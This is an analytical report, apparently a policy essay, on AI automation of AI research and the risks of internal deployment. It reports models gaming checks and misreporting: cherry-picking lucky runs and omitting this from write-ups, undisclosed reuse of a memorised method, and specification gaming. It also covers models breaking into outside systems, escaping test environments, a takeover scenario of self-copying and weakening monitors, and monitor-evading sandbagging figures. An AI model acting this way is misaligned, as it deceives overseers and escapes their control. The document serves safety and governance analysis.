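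METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR's doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the measure is becoming less dependable for the newest models, the ones that matter for a rating.

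### Research with a score to aim at

Agents now sometimes do better than experts when a program can check the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip to try to improve its scores on public safety benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

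The agents had to devise their own methods, and the best of these beat the researchers' methods. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because it sets their best methods against what people could do in a single working day. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not been optimising and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so their benefit was not limited to raising one score.

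A smaller experiment shows progress between models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a report on LessWrong, describes an attempt to beat the speed record for training an image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best known solution, which took 1.98 seconds. Anthropic's newer model Fable cut the time to 1.828 seconds, a 7.6% improvement, by shrinking the images. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, partly knowingly, and people had to do a lot of regrading to identify the real gain.

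OpenAI's security tests are a more striking case of unguided work. Its experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, and they were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. With up to 64 copies working as assistants, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The build it attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to that release. The work required a long search through a large, unfamiliar codebase, with many dead ends. But the model could always tell whether it had succeeded, because an attack either works or fails.

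AI research often gives no such signal. A new training method might raise a score only by chance, only because it uses more compute, or only in smaller models. Someone has to decide which of these happened before building on the result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the AI as Normal Technology site, argues that success on narrow, verifiable tasks has led people to speculate too readily that recursive self-improvement is near.

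### Research without one

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether an agent could invent a method that people had recently invented. Owen and Bye chose a 2026 paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each started from a strong older method and had to develop a new post-training technique that scored better, with 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

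On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. However, its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time. Even that improvement seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models overstated what they had done. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of handing the research to a model.

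Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper came out while Epoch AI was finishing its report. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. None matched the original, so the models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

The test covered only one invention and set a high standard. A published method is a success selected from many attempts, and a competent researcher with the same 3,000 hours might well have failed to match it too. The false reporting is more troubling for a company that wants to rely on agents, because an ordinary researcher who found nothing would be expected to report that.

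The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues covered more of the research process. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

R&D World reported how some runs went wrong. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after the AI reviewer it was using had recommended rejection again. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 budget in a little over two days and left about 100 hours unused. The agents could check the time and their remaining budget at any time, so a lack of information does not explain these failures.

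Before the experiment, two-thirds of the coauthors who answered a survey thought limits in the supporting software could explain a failure. The team therefore repeated one of the experiments with a stronger version of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and saw nearly all of the same failures. This makes the software a less likely explanation, although a single repeat cannot rule it out.

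A larger set of tasks gave a similar result in November. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), the company Synthetic Sciences tested five models on 25 machine-learning research problems. The agents had 12 hours and access to H100 chips, and they had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that produces ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. In the best-known positive result so far, one of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so this result shows that a system can produce a coherent paper, but is much weaker evidence that the research was worth doing.

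### What the companies' records show

Company records cover real work on production codebases, which hardly any of these tests do. OpenAI's records cover most of its researchers' use of coding agents in 2026. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

At the start of the year, the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Until June, agents worked fewer hours in total than people. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday.

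The last figure uses OpenAI's definition of a workday as eight hours, so a single agent running day and night supplies three workdays every day. The average therefore amounts to about one agent per researcher running nonstop, rather than three extra employees. The measure also counts the hours of an agent that makes no progress the same as those of an agent that fixes a serious bug.

OpenAI classified this activity using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and monitoring of training runs have also grown noticeably. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what agents write.

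That share understates how much agents could be contributing to plans, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct description is better evidence. The company says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

Between January and July, agents became more successful at tasks of several lengths, according to an automated classifier. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 35% without intervention. The records do not separate interventions that saved a failing project from those that corrected a file name. The classifier also leaves out tasks whose outcome it could not determine.

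Some of the most convincing evidence is informal. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions moved. People seem to be getting answers from agents that they used to get from colleagues, which frees time for them and their colleagues.

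Anthropic has published a figure that relates more closely to the 2023 definition. It estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The steep rise could partly reflect how the ratings work. If a task counts as led by Claude only once Claude does most of the directing, a modest improvement could move many tasks past that cutoff at about the same time.

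Claude's share of the code is much larger. Infobae reported in October, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The gap between 90% and 26% shows that code share is a poor measure of who is doing the research, since an engineer can specify every change and still let Claude write all the code.

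Writing 45 times as much code does not mean making anything close to 45 times as much progress, because the parts of a project that people still do take as long as before. Some of the extra code may also be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

### Why uplift is hard to read from these figures

The 2025 definition of High depends on uplift, and measuring uplift properly requires a comparison. A company could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without the model and time them. Usage records can't replace this comparison, because the researchers who use agents most may already have been the most productive, or may have had the projects best suited to agents.

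The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, rising together with the use of Codex. The company notes that its compute also grew significantly, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI says its findings fit a common impression among staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but it does not quantify the speed-up.

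Anthropic staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. People who like a tool may overestimate the time it saves because they forget how long they spent checking its work.

Even a good randomised trial would show how much faster people finish the tasks in it, but not how much sooner the company will have a better model. Researchers who finish one task faster may just wait longer for chips. A trial would also miss projects that nobody would have started without agents. Trials become harder to run as agents spread, because researchers who supervise several agents at once have no natural way of working without them to use as a comparison.

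### Do the models of 2026 meet the 2023 definition?

A model can now be rated High without meeting the 2023 definition, which requires it to do open-ended, novel tasks on the production codebase that are a significant step towards self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating therefore does not by itself show that it can do such tasks.

There is now little doubt that two of these conditions are met. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic work on production code every day, and some of that work contributes directly to the next model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. This gives models a role in an essential step in building a new model, though supervising a training run is not open-ended research.

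Novelty is less of an obstacle than the Epoch AI test might suggest. The project in OpenAI's pull-request example is not an invention on the level of SDPO. A model that fails to match a new research paper can still carry out a project of this kind, even with no finished solution to copy. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested came up with training methods that worked, without needing people's ideas.

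The disagreement is mainly about the word "open-ended". The strongest evidence that models meet this condition is GPT-5.6 Sol's post-training of the smaller model Luna, which The Decoder reported. The prompt was fairly underspecified, the product was a model that OpenAI wanted, and the job was very close to the one in the 2023 example. If GPT-5.6 Sol chose the data and the experiments itself, it did what OpenAI had described. If it mostly followed a recipe that the company had used for earlier models, its work was long and difficult engineering but would not count as open-ended research.

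However, OpenAI's description of its research intern specifies "well-defined" tasks under human direction, which is nearly the opposite of open-ended research. The frequent interventions in longer tasks also suggest a limited ability to do open-ended research, as do the failures in tests where agents had to choose their own measure of success. The evidence is also older than the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI wrote about the intern ten weeks before releasing that model, and the experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues used earlier models.

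More recently, OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. The 2023 definition does not mention honest reporting, but a reviewer who has to redo the analysis to find out whether a training method worked is doing part of the open-ended task.

Whether models meet the definition depends on a question OpenAI left open in 2023, which is whether a model "can execute" such tasks if it does so once or only if it does so dependably. If once is enough, the definition is probably met, because a model has post-trained another model from a loose prompt, and later models are better at nearly every part of that job. If the model must be dependable, the public evidence is not enough to show that the definition is met. Agents still need help with more than half of the day-long tasks they complete, and they often misjudge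 their own results when no program can check them.

The first reading fits the purpose of the 2023 threshold better. OpenAI set the High threshold where it did because it expected "an immediate speedup for AI research" at that level, and it now reports that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research. It also required full autonomy only for the Critical level, so a model that still needs some supervision could meet the High threshold.

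Under the old rules, OpenAI would then have had to delay releasing GPT-6.2 Astra until safeguards lowered the model's rating, though OpenAI's researchers could have used it in the meantime.

OpenAI could settle most of the remaining doubt with records it already keeps. It would need to choose projects where an agent was given a goal but no plan, count every human intervention, note what each one changed, and report how often colleagues merged the result and how often the new model was better. A few dozen such projects would be better evidence of whether a model meets the 2023 definition than another point on any of the five tests.

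## Why use inside the company carries risk before any release

An AI model can cause harm before its developer releases it. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and an agent may do things that nobody asked for. If the model also does AI research, its mistakes or hidden aims could affect later models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing a model before release to crash-testing a car before sale, but unlike an unreleased model, a car that never leaves the factory hardly endangers the public. OpenAI's 2023 rules allowed the company's own researchers to keep using a High model while the company held back its release. That addresses danger from customers but not these other risks.

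### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". By this definition, GPT-6.2 Astra stopped being internally deployed the day OpenAI released it, even if the company's researchers kept using it for the same work.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject that definition for this reason in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use the model.

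| Case | Available only inside the company? | Does a privileged task? |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased checkpoint under evaluation | Yes | No, because it is the thing under test |
| A coding agent for all staff, which customers can also buy | No | Yes, when staff use it on research or training code |
| An unreleased agent that starts training runs | Yes | Yes |
| A model that grades or supervises another model's training | Only if unreleased | Yes |

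A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, often from partway through training. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve "internal deployment" for systems that already do useful work, so they would probably class testing a checkpoint as development. But a test can give a model tools and hours of freedom to act. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing internally, including a research prototype it never meant to release, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that internal use can harm outsiders before any release, but not that it accelerates research.

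A coding agent available to all staff may do privileged work for an engineer but none for a colleague in sales. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) take a middle position on models that customers can also buy, counting the internal version if it has greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Most agents that work on a developer's private code would qualify because of their access.

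An unreleased agent that starts training runs is the clearest case of internal use under every definition. It also shows how hard it can be to separate use from development, since the agent is used to develop another model.

A model used to grade another model's outputs during training is easy to overlook, because it may produce only scores and employees may never talk to it. Yet training pushes the new model towards whatever the grader scores highly. Stix and colleagues allow for this kind of use when they note that a model's only users could be other AI systems.

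Charnock and colleagues' definition works best for a High model, but it leaves out tests and an executive's use of an unreleased model to plan a political campaign. To cover every case, internal deployment has to mean any use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. That includes a lot of harmless use, so a company cannot decide which precautions it needs from this broader definition alone.

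### How internal use differs from public use

Customers usually send requests through an interface that limits and records them, without access to the model's weights. Kwon and Casper write that a system used inside the company can get permission to read private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues, writing in April 2025, add that it might be able to alter its own training or oversight, or that of its successors. At the time, there was no public evidence of what access companies were granting. Companies have since reported that agents write most of their code and monitor training runs, which makes the broader kinds of access more plausible.

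Employees may also use "helpful-only" versions of the model, which comply with any request. Developers keep these versions partly to measure what a model could do without its restraints. Anthropic used such a version of Claude Mythos Preview in a virology trial, according to Delaney and colleagues. Some employees may be able to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. As Stix and colleagues point out, an employee who controls the system prompt could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest.

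Fewer people look for faults in a model used only inside the company. Customers, journalists, academics and competitors all examine a public model, and Kwon and Casper note that companies often respond when these people find problems. With an internal model, outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them.

Internal use also tends to start early. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before making it widely available to staff. A day may be enough to find crude misbehaviour, but it is very little time to examine an agent that can work for many hours on one task. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether outside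 safety tests had finished before broad internal use began, the answers ranged from "before" to "after".

Companies release public products in versions because customers want consistent behavior. Kwon and Casper argue that internal systems lack this pressure, so staff can retrain them or connect them to new tools at any time. A safety test covers the system as it was on the day of the test. If engineers then give the same model permission to start training runs, the old result is weak evidence about the new risk, even though the weights have not changed.

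### Capability can rise faster than testing and oversight

If research agents speed up progress, new models will arrive sooner, but testing each one may not speed up as much. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that raises the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold, so that a year of ordinary progress takes six months.

Suppose a company starts using a better model every 20 weeks and needs 8 weeks to test each one. The tests finish 12 weeks before the next model arrives. If progress doubles in speed, the next model is ready after 10 weeks, which leaves 2 weeks. At five times the ordinary pace, which is OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical, a new model is ready every 4 weeks, and two more will have arrived by the time the first has been tested.

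The company could test each model before using it internally, but the better a model is at research, the more progress the company loses with each week of waiting. Stix and colleagues expect companies to replace a working model as soon as they have a better one. The new model would probably get the permissions and trust that people had given the old one. Its developers might discover a dangerous ability only when something went wrong. If the model were good at hacking or evading monitors, it would already have access to the systems where those abilities do the most damage.

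Agents can help write and run tests, so the 8 weeks would probably shrink too. But some tests are hard to speed up. Testers can only find out how an agent behaves towards the end of a three-day project by letting it work for three days. Tests also stop being informative as models improve, and Stix and colleagues warn that rapid progress would leave less time to build replacements. People also have to read the results, and agents already produce far more code than their human colleagues can check line by line.

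Testers were already struggling before any dramatic acceleration in AI development. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that fast development and rapidly rising compute costs were straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Part of the problem is a shortage of money, which a company or a government could fix. The danger therefore depends on how much companies spend on testing as well as on how fast their models improve. If testing keeps lagging behind development, the danger exists even without a full intelligence explosion.

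### A misaligned model could influence its successors

A model can become misaligned because its developers mistakenly rewarded the wrong behaviour, or because it learned to behave well in training but not in new situations. Stix and colleagues are most worried about scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned aims covertly and strategically. A scheming model would behave well while people were watching, so ordinary tests might not reveal its aims.

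One scenario for how a company could lose control of an AI system begins when it gives the system a broad mission to improve AI research. The system does well at first, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, and the company gives it harder projects and more resources. Then it runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its objective. It works around one of them without anyone noticing, and the project succeeds, so training rewards the evasion along with the useful work. Over many projects, the system learns to gather resources, avoid oversight and protect its goal from interference. It copies itself to places its developers do not know about, weakens the monitoring, and passes its aims on to its successors. By the time people discover this, the company may be unable to regain control.

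For a High model, the step that matters most is influencing its successors, and Delaney and colleagues list several ways this could happen. A model could tamper with the synthetic data, practice tasks or alignment examples it produces for the next model. It could corrupt the training code or the AI systems that grade the new model's answers. It could also distort the evaluations that would reveal the problem. Tampered data may be hard to recognise. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Cloud and others, who found that language models can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in the data they generate.

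A milder version of this problem can arise without scheming or intent. Suppose a grader scores confident answers slightly higher than accurate ones. The model it helps to train will learn to sound confident, and if that model grades the next one, the bias may grow. Epoch AI found that current models already overstate their research results, so this kind of fault is much easier to imagine than a secret plan.

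The scheming version requires a lot to go wrong. The model needs an aim that persists across many separate tasks and copies, enough access to act on it, and the ability to evade monitoring. It also has to be able to make a successor share its aim, which may be difficult even for researchers who are openly trying to align a model. In 2025, Stix and colleagues could cite only clumsy scheming in controlled experiments.

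Outside evidence from 2026 makes parts of the scenario more credible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR asked whether the agents might try to start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep working without the staff's approval or knowledge, and whether they could succeed. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and the companies have since built several stronger models.

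Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute later recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests. One was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. These tests and the METR study show that a developer cannot assume its agents will stay within their instructions. However, breaking rules to complete a task is different from pursuing a lasting hidden aim, and neither the tests nor the study showed a model corrupting its successor.

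A model that did research at a human pace could still leave a flaw in the next model, so this danger, unlike a shortage of testing time, does not depend on fast progress. Faster progress would make the flaw harder to catch, because developers would have less time to examine each model before it began work on the next.

### A company could gain power that outsiders cannot see

Even a perfectly obedient model might be dangerous if it gave a few people too much power. Stix and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. Governments can watch for new data centres and large chip purchases, but a company that improves only its software needs neither, so its capabilities could grow greatly without visible signs. It could then use a vast AI workforce in other industries, where competitors with human employees could not keep up. Regulators and trade unions, the usual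 checks on a large company, might be too slow or have too little leverage to restrain it.

The company might gain political power without planning to. If a government came to depend on its systems for military or intelligence work, the people who controlled those systems would have influence that no voter had given them. Stix and colleagues also describe a deliberate version, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's newest system and begin to use it for their own purposes, perhaps gradually, and eventually against an elected government. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, some of whom may refuse or reveal the plan, but AI systems could do much of their work.

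This scenario depends more than the others on the disputed argument for runaway progress. If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, a company will need many more chips, and outsiders will be able to see it buying them. A modest lead over competitors would not allow anyone to overthrow a state.

The scenario also assumes that companies will keep their best models to themselves. They would have a reason to, because selling a model that speeds up AI research also helps competitors. So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general sale, but cited the model's hacking ability as the reason. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it had rated the model High in self-improvement. Companies also need revenue to pay for compute, and Delaney and colleagues note that the period of internal-only use has shortened since GPT-4.

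A short delay can still hide a large lead if progress is fast. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a six-week head start amounts to a factor of about 1.3. At five times that pace, it would be a factor of about three and a half. Outsiders who judged the company by its public models would then underestimate it much more than they do today, even if it released them just as promptly.

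### Why restricting a model to trusted users fits badly

For many dangerous abilities, a developer can reduce the risk by choosing who can use the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners, who could use it to find and fix flaws. A criminal with the same model might have exploited those flaws, so keeping criminals out removed much of the danger. OpenAI relied on the same idea in 2023 when it suggested limiting a High model to trusted parties.

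A developer's own researchers are the users it trusts most, and they are also the ones who would use the model to accelerate AI research. They could do so just by doing their jobs well, without any carelessness or malice. Keeping the model from outsiders wouldn't stop any of this work, and might even speed it up if the company gives its researchers the chips that would otherwise have served customers.

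Limiting access to fewer people inside the company would not help much either. Ten people can direct thousands of agents, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much research the model is doing. Vetting users does not protect against a misaligned model, which could pursue its own aims while working for an honest researcher. A very short list of users could also worsen the concentration of power. Stix and colleagues warn that when only a company's leaders can use a system, hardly anyone is in a position to object.

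Restricted access is still useful against theft and misuse by employees. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, describe internal models as prime targets for sophisticated attackers, including nation-states. METR adds that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping it, but that the risk of theft remains for as long as the company keeps the weights. To slow or control the research itself, a company would have to limit what the model may do and how much compute it gets, and decide who checks its work. Most proposals for conditions on internal use try to do this.

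### The case for using a model internally first

A company that released a model without using it first would leave its customers to find the faults. Internal use exposes the model to real work while the number of users is still small. The company knows who those users are, can record everything the model does, and can switch it off without interrupting anyone's service. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this, because other people have copies.

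Internal use has also helped companies find weaknesses in their defences. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have both reported agents escaping from test environments during internal testing. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic had first used such agents after release, it would have had less time to find these weaknesses.

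Safety researchers also need access to strong models. They study misbehaviour in the models that show it and increasingly use agents to develop remedies, as in the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear that alignment will not keep up with other abilities. Both could be right for a time, since agents may improve safety research a lot and capability research even more, particularly if capability gains are easier to measure.

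These are good reasons to prefer careful internal use to immediate release, but they are a weaker defence of how companies have used AI internally, because a company that can monitor its agents may not always do so. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had been closely monitoring only its "highest risk workloads". In August it introduced automatic alerts, which should reach staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. The new protections increase the compute needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%, which gives a company racing its competitors a reason to use weaker protections.

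Stix and colleagues think that companies have weaker incentives to make internal models safe, because customers and reputation are not directly at stake. This is only partly convincing, since a company still has strong reasons to stop an agent from damaging its code or leaking its weights. The incentive is weaker for harm that would fall mostly on other people, such as a dangerous concentration of power in the company's own hands.

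A company may also find it harder to pause its agents as they take over more of the work. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, other research and work on its products continued. A company whose agents ran most of its experiments could still switch them off, but that would halt most of its research, so its managers would need much stronger evidence of danger before agreeing to it.

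## Proposals for lower thresholds and conditions on internal use

Critics of the 2023 framework wanted OpenAI either to lower its limits on model autonomy or to set conditions on how its own staff could use a High model. Researchers have since worked out many such conditions, from tests before internal use to regular reports for governments. OpenAI adopted several of them in August and September 2026, but did so because its new model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking. Its published rules still require much less of a model that is High only in self-improvement.

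### Akash's objection

Akash, a writer on AI policy, put the objection most directly in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from soon after the framework came out. Much of the post is praise for OpenAI's clear writing, its sample tests and its plans for emergency drills. The criticism of the autonomy threshold takes only a few sentences:

1. OpenAI's staff may use a High model inside the company.
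2. By definition, such a model can do open-ended research that is a significant step towards self-improvement.
3. Internal use would therefore have "a substantial chance" of producing the progress needed for an intelligence explosion.

Akash concluded that OpenAI should either lower the autonomy threshold or describe specific procedures for preventing an uncontrolled intelligence explosion.

Steps 1 and 2 are fair readings of the framework. Step 3 is a forecast, and Akash gave no number or argument for it. OpenAI had doubted that solving such tasks would show that a model could orchestrate a series of improvements, so a High model might speed up research only once.

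A bounded speedup would weaken the case for a halt much more than the case for procedures. A company that halts bears the full burden even if the explosion never comes, whereas a plan for responding to runaway progress imposes little burden until it is needed. Stix and colleagues therefore want companies to commit in advance to measures that take effect only when particular warning signs appear. For example, a company could let its research agents work normally but promise not to give them any new permissions if the time needed for a given gain fell by half. The weakness is that such a sign appears only after progress has sped up.

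Procedures are also worth having even without an explosion, because a misaligned agent could corrupt its successor at any pace of research. So step 3 does not have to be very likely to justify Akash's second option, though it matters more for the first.

### What a lower threshold would change

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a High rating held back a model's release and triggered tighter security. Lowering the High threshold would have brought in both measures sooner, but it would not by itself have stopped OpenAI's researchers and other staff from using the model.

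A lower Critical threshold would have affected internal use only if it covered tasks like the pull-request example. Even then, it might not have restricted that use, because the rule for Critical models limited their further development and did not mention using them to develop other models. At least one reader assumed in 2024 that OpenAI could not deploy a Critical model internally, which is a natural reading of the framework's intent, but OpenAI never wrote that rule down. A lower threshold would therefore have needed added wording about internal use.

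Zvi wanted to go further than Akash. He described a High model as "very much on the edge" of recursive self-improvement and would have halted development at that level, at least until research on aligning such systems had progressed further. He was worried even about a model halfway between Medium and High.

Zvi also thought that stopping at Critical was too late, because the company would already have a Critical model. He wanted OpenAI to stop as soon as further training might plausibly take a model over the threshold, without counting any safeguards. Suppose a company tests a model each time its effective compute doubles. If the model is below the threshold at 100 units, it could cross at 130 and nobody would know until the next test at 200. Under Zvi's rule, the company would have to stop at 100 unless it could show that the model would still be below the threshold at 200. This adds a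 margin of safety without changing the definition of Critical, but it depends on forecasts of what more training will do.

One objection to any halt is that safety researchers need strong models too. In a 2024 discussion of company frameworks, one participant argued that most of the useful options for safety involve deploying models at about this level, with countermeasures. The participant thought that very careful use of existing methods, mostly forms of "control" (limiting the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned), could keep the risk of catastrophe below 5%. Getting it below 1% would probably take something stronger. These are one person's estimates, and many people would consider a 5% risk far too high.

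A halt can exempt safety work, as OpenAI's 2023 limit on development did, and Zvi agreed that it should. But it is hard to decide what qualifies, because an agent that finds faults in training runs can uncover misaligned behaviour but also help the company train a stronger model sooner. Zvi warned that people can easily fool themselves when making such decisions. An exemption would be more credible if the team that wanted a training run did not also decide whether it counted as safety research.

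### Securing the weights and sharing the decision

In 2023 OpenAI promised to harden its security before a model reached High, but did not specify which attackers it had to be able to stop. Akash proposed that OpenAI be able to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its models by the time it develops one that is High in any category, and stop governments by the time it develops a Critical one. For autonomy, Akash wanted the protection against governments to be in place by High, because a stolen research model could significantly speed up AI progress elsewhere.

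Stix and colleagues propose a similar standard with a later deadline: at least level 4 on RAND's security scale by the time a company's internal systems can replace a top AI researcher. That requires much more ability than the task in the pull-request example. They would also bar employees from running large, unmonitored fine-tuning jobs, since an employee could use one to remove a model's safeguards. Acharya and Delaney judged in 2025 that the industry's security was probably insufficient against the most advanced attackers, so a strict version of Akash's schedule might have delayed development for some time.

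Akash and Zvi both objected that OpenAI's leadership made the decisions and only the board could overrule them. Akash wanted the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team each to have a veto over developing or deploying a model. Zvi wanted risky steps to require approval from each of the Preparedness team, the advisory group, leadership and the board, any of which could also stop work in an emergency. He cited the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the fatal launch but not prevent it.

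A veto attached to a job is less secure if the company's leadership can fill or eliminate that job. OpenAI's leadership appointed the advisory group's chair, and the company dissolved the Preparedness team in July 2026, so a veto held by the head of that team could have disappeared too. The veto would also have needed to cover internal use explicitly, because OpenAI's 2023 definition of deployment did not include it.

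Stix and colleagues address both problems by separating testing from approval. A team inside the company would test each new system and write a report, and an independent board would decide which staff, if any, could use the system and for what. Outside experts could sit on the board at first, and government officials might replace them as the systems became more important to national security. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an outside board can fail if somebody else has the power to disband or overrule it.

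### Conditions on internal use

In *DeepMind's “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman compared several companies' policies and made the gap in OpenAI's rules a central complaint. He wrote that OpenAI's thresholds were "way too high" and that it had "nothing about internal deployment". In the comments he used the milder phrase "almost no protections", which is more accurate because OpenAI's security measures could limit which employees had access. He worried less about employees misusing a model than about the model scheming and escaping while the company used it to build AI.

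Google DeepMind's framework had the same gap as OpenAI's. A senior Google DeepMind employee replied to Stein-Perlman that "deployment" in the framework meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, and that AI research ability would "require thinking about internal deployments". Since then, researchers have proposed conditions that apply directly to internal use.

#### Tests before use

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a system before staff start using it, and decide in advance which results will lead to restrictions. They give priority to tests for scheming, because a scheming model could deliberately do badly on all the other tests. They say companies should eventually also check whether their safeguards would hold against a model that had passed the scheming tests but was still trying to get around the safeguards. If a result is bad enough, the company might not use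 the system at all.

One objection is that such tests are unreliable, and OpenAI has published evidence for this. Its testers told Astra to underperform and avoid detection. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning detected less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. The same kind of monitor detected nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Monorepo-Bench, a coding test in which models make requested changes, the monitor detected none of Astra's deliberate failures, and the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring detected 2.1% of them.

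Although Astra was following instructions, these results show that a company could test a model, find it below a research threshold and have no reliable way of knowing that it had held back. Monitoring worked much better against harmful actions, because they leave traces, while a deliberately poor answer looks much like an honest mistake. When Astra exploited a trap that testers had set for it, a monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught it every time.

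A company can learn a lot when a model fails a test, but a pass leaves some uncertainty. The company should therefore not give the model full access just because it passed. Starting with limited access and watching what the model does can make up for some of that uncertainty.

#### Staged access

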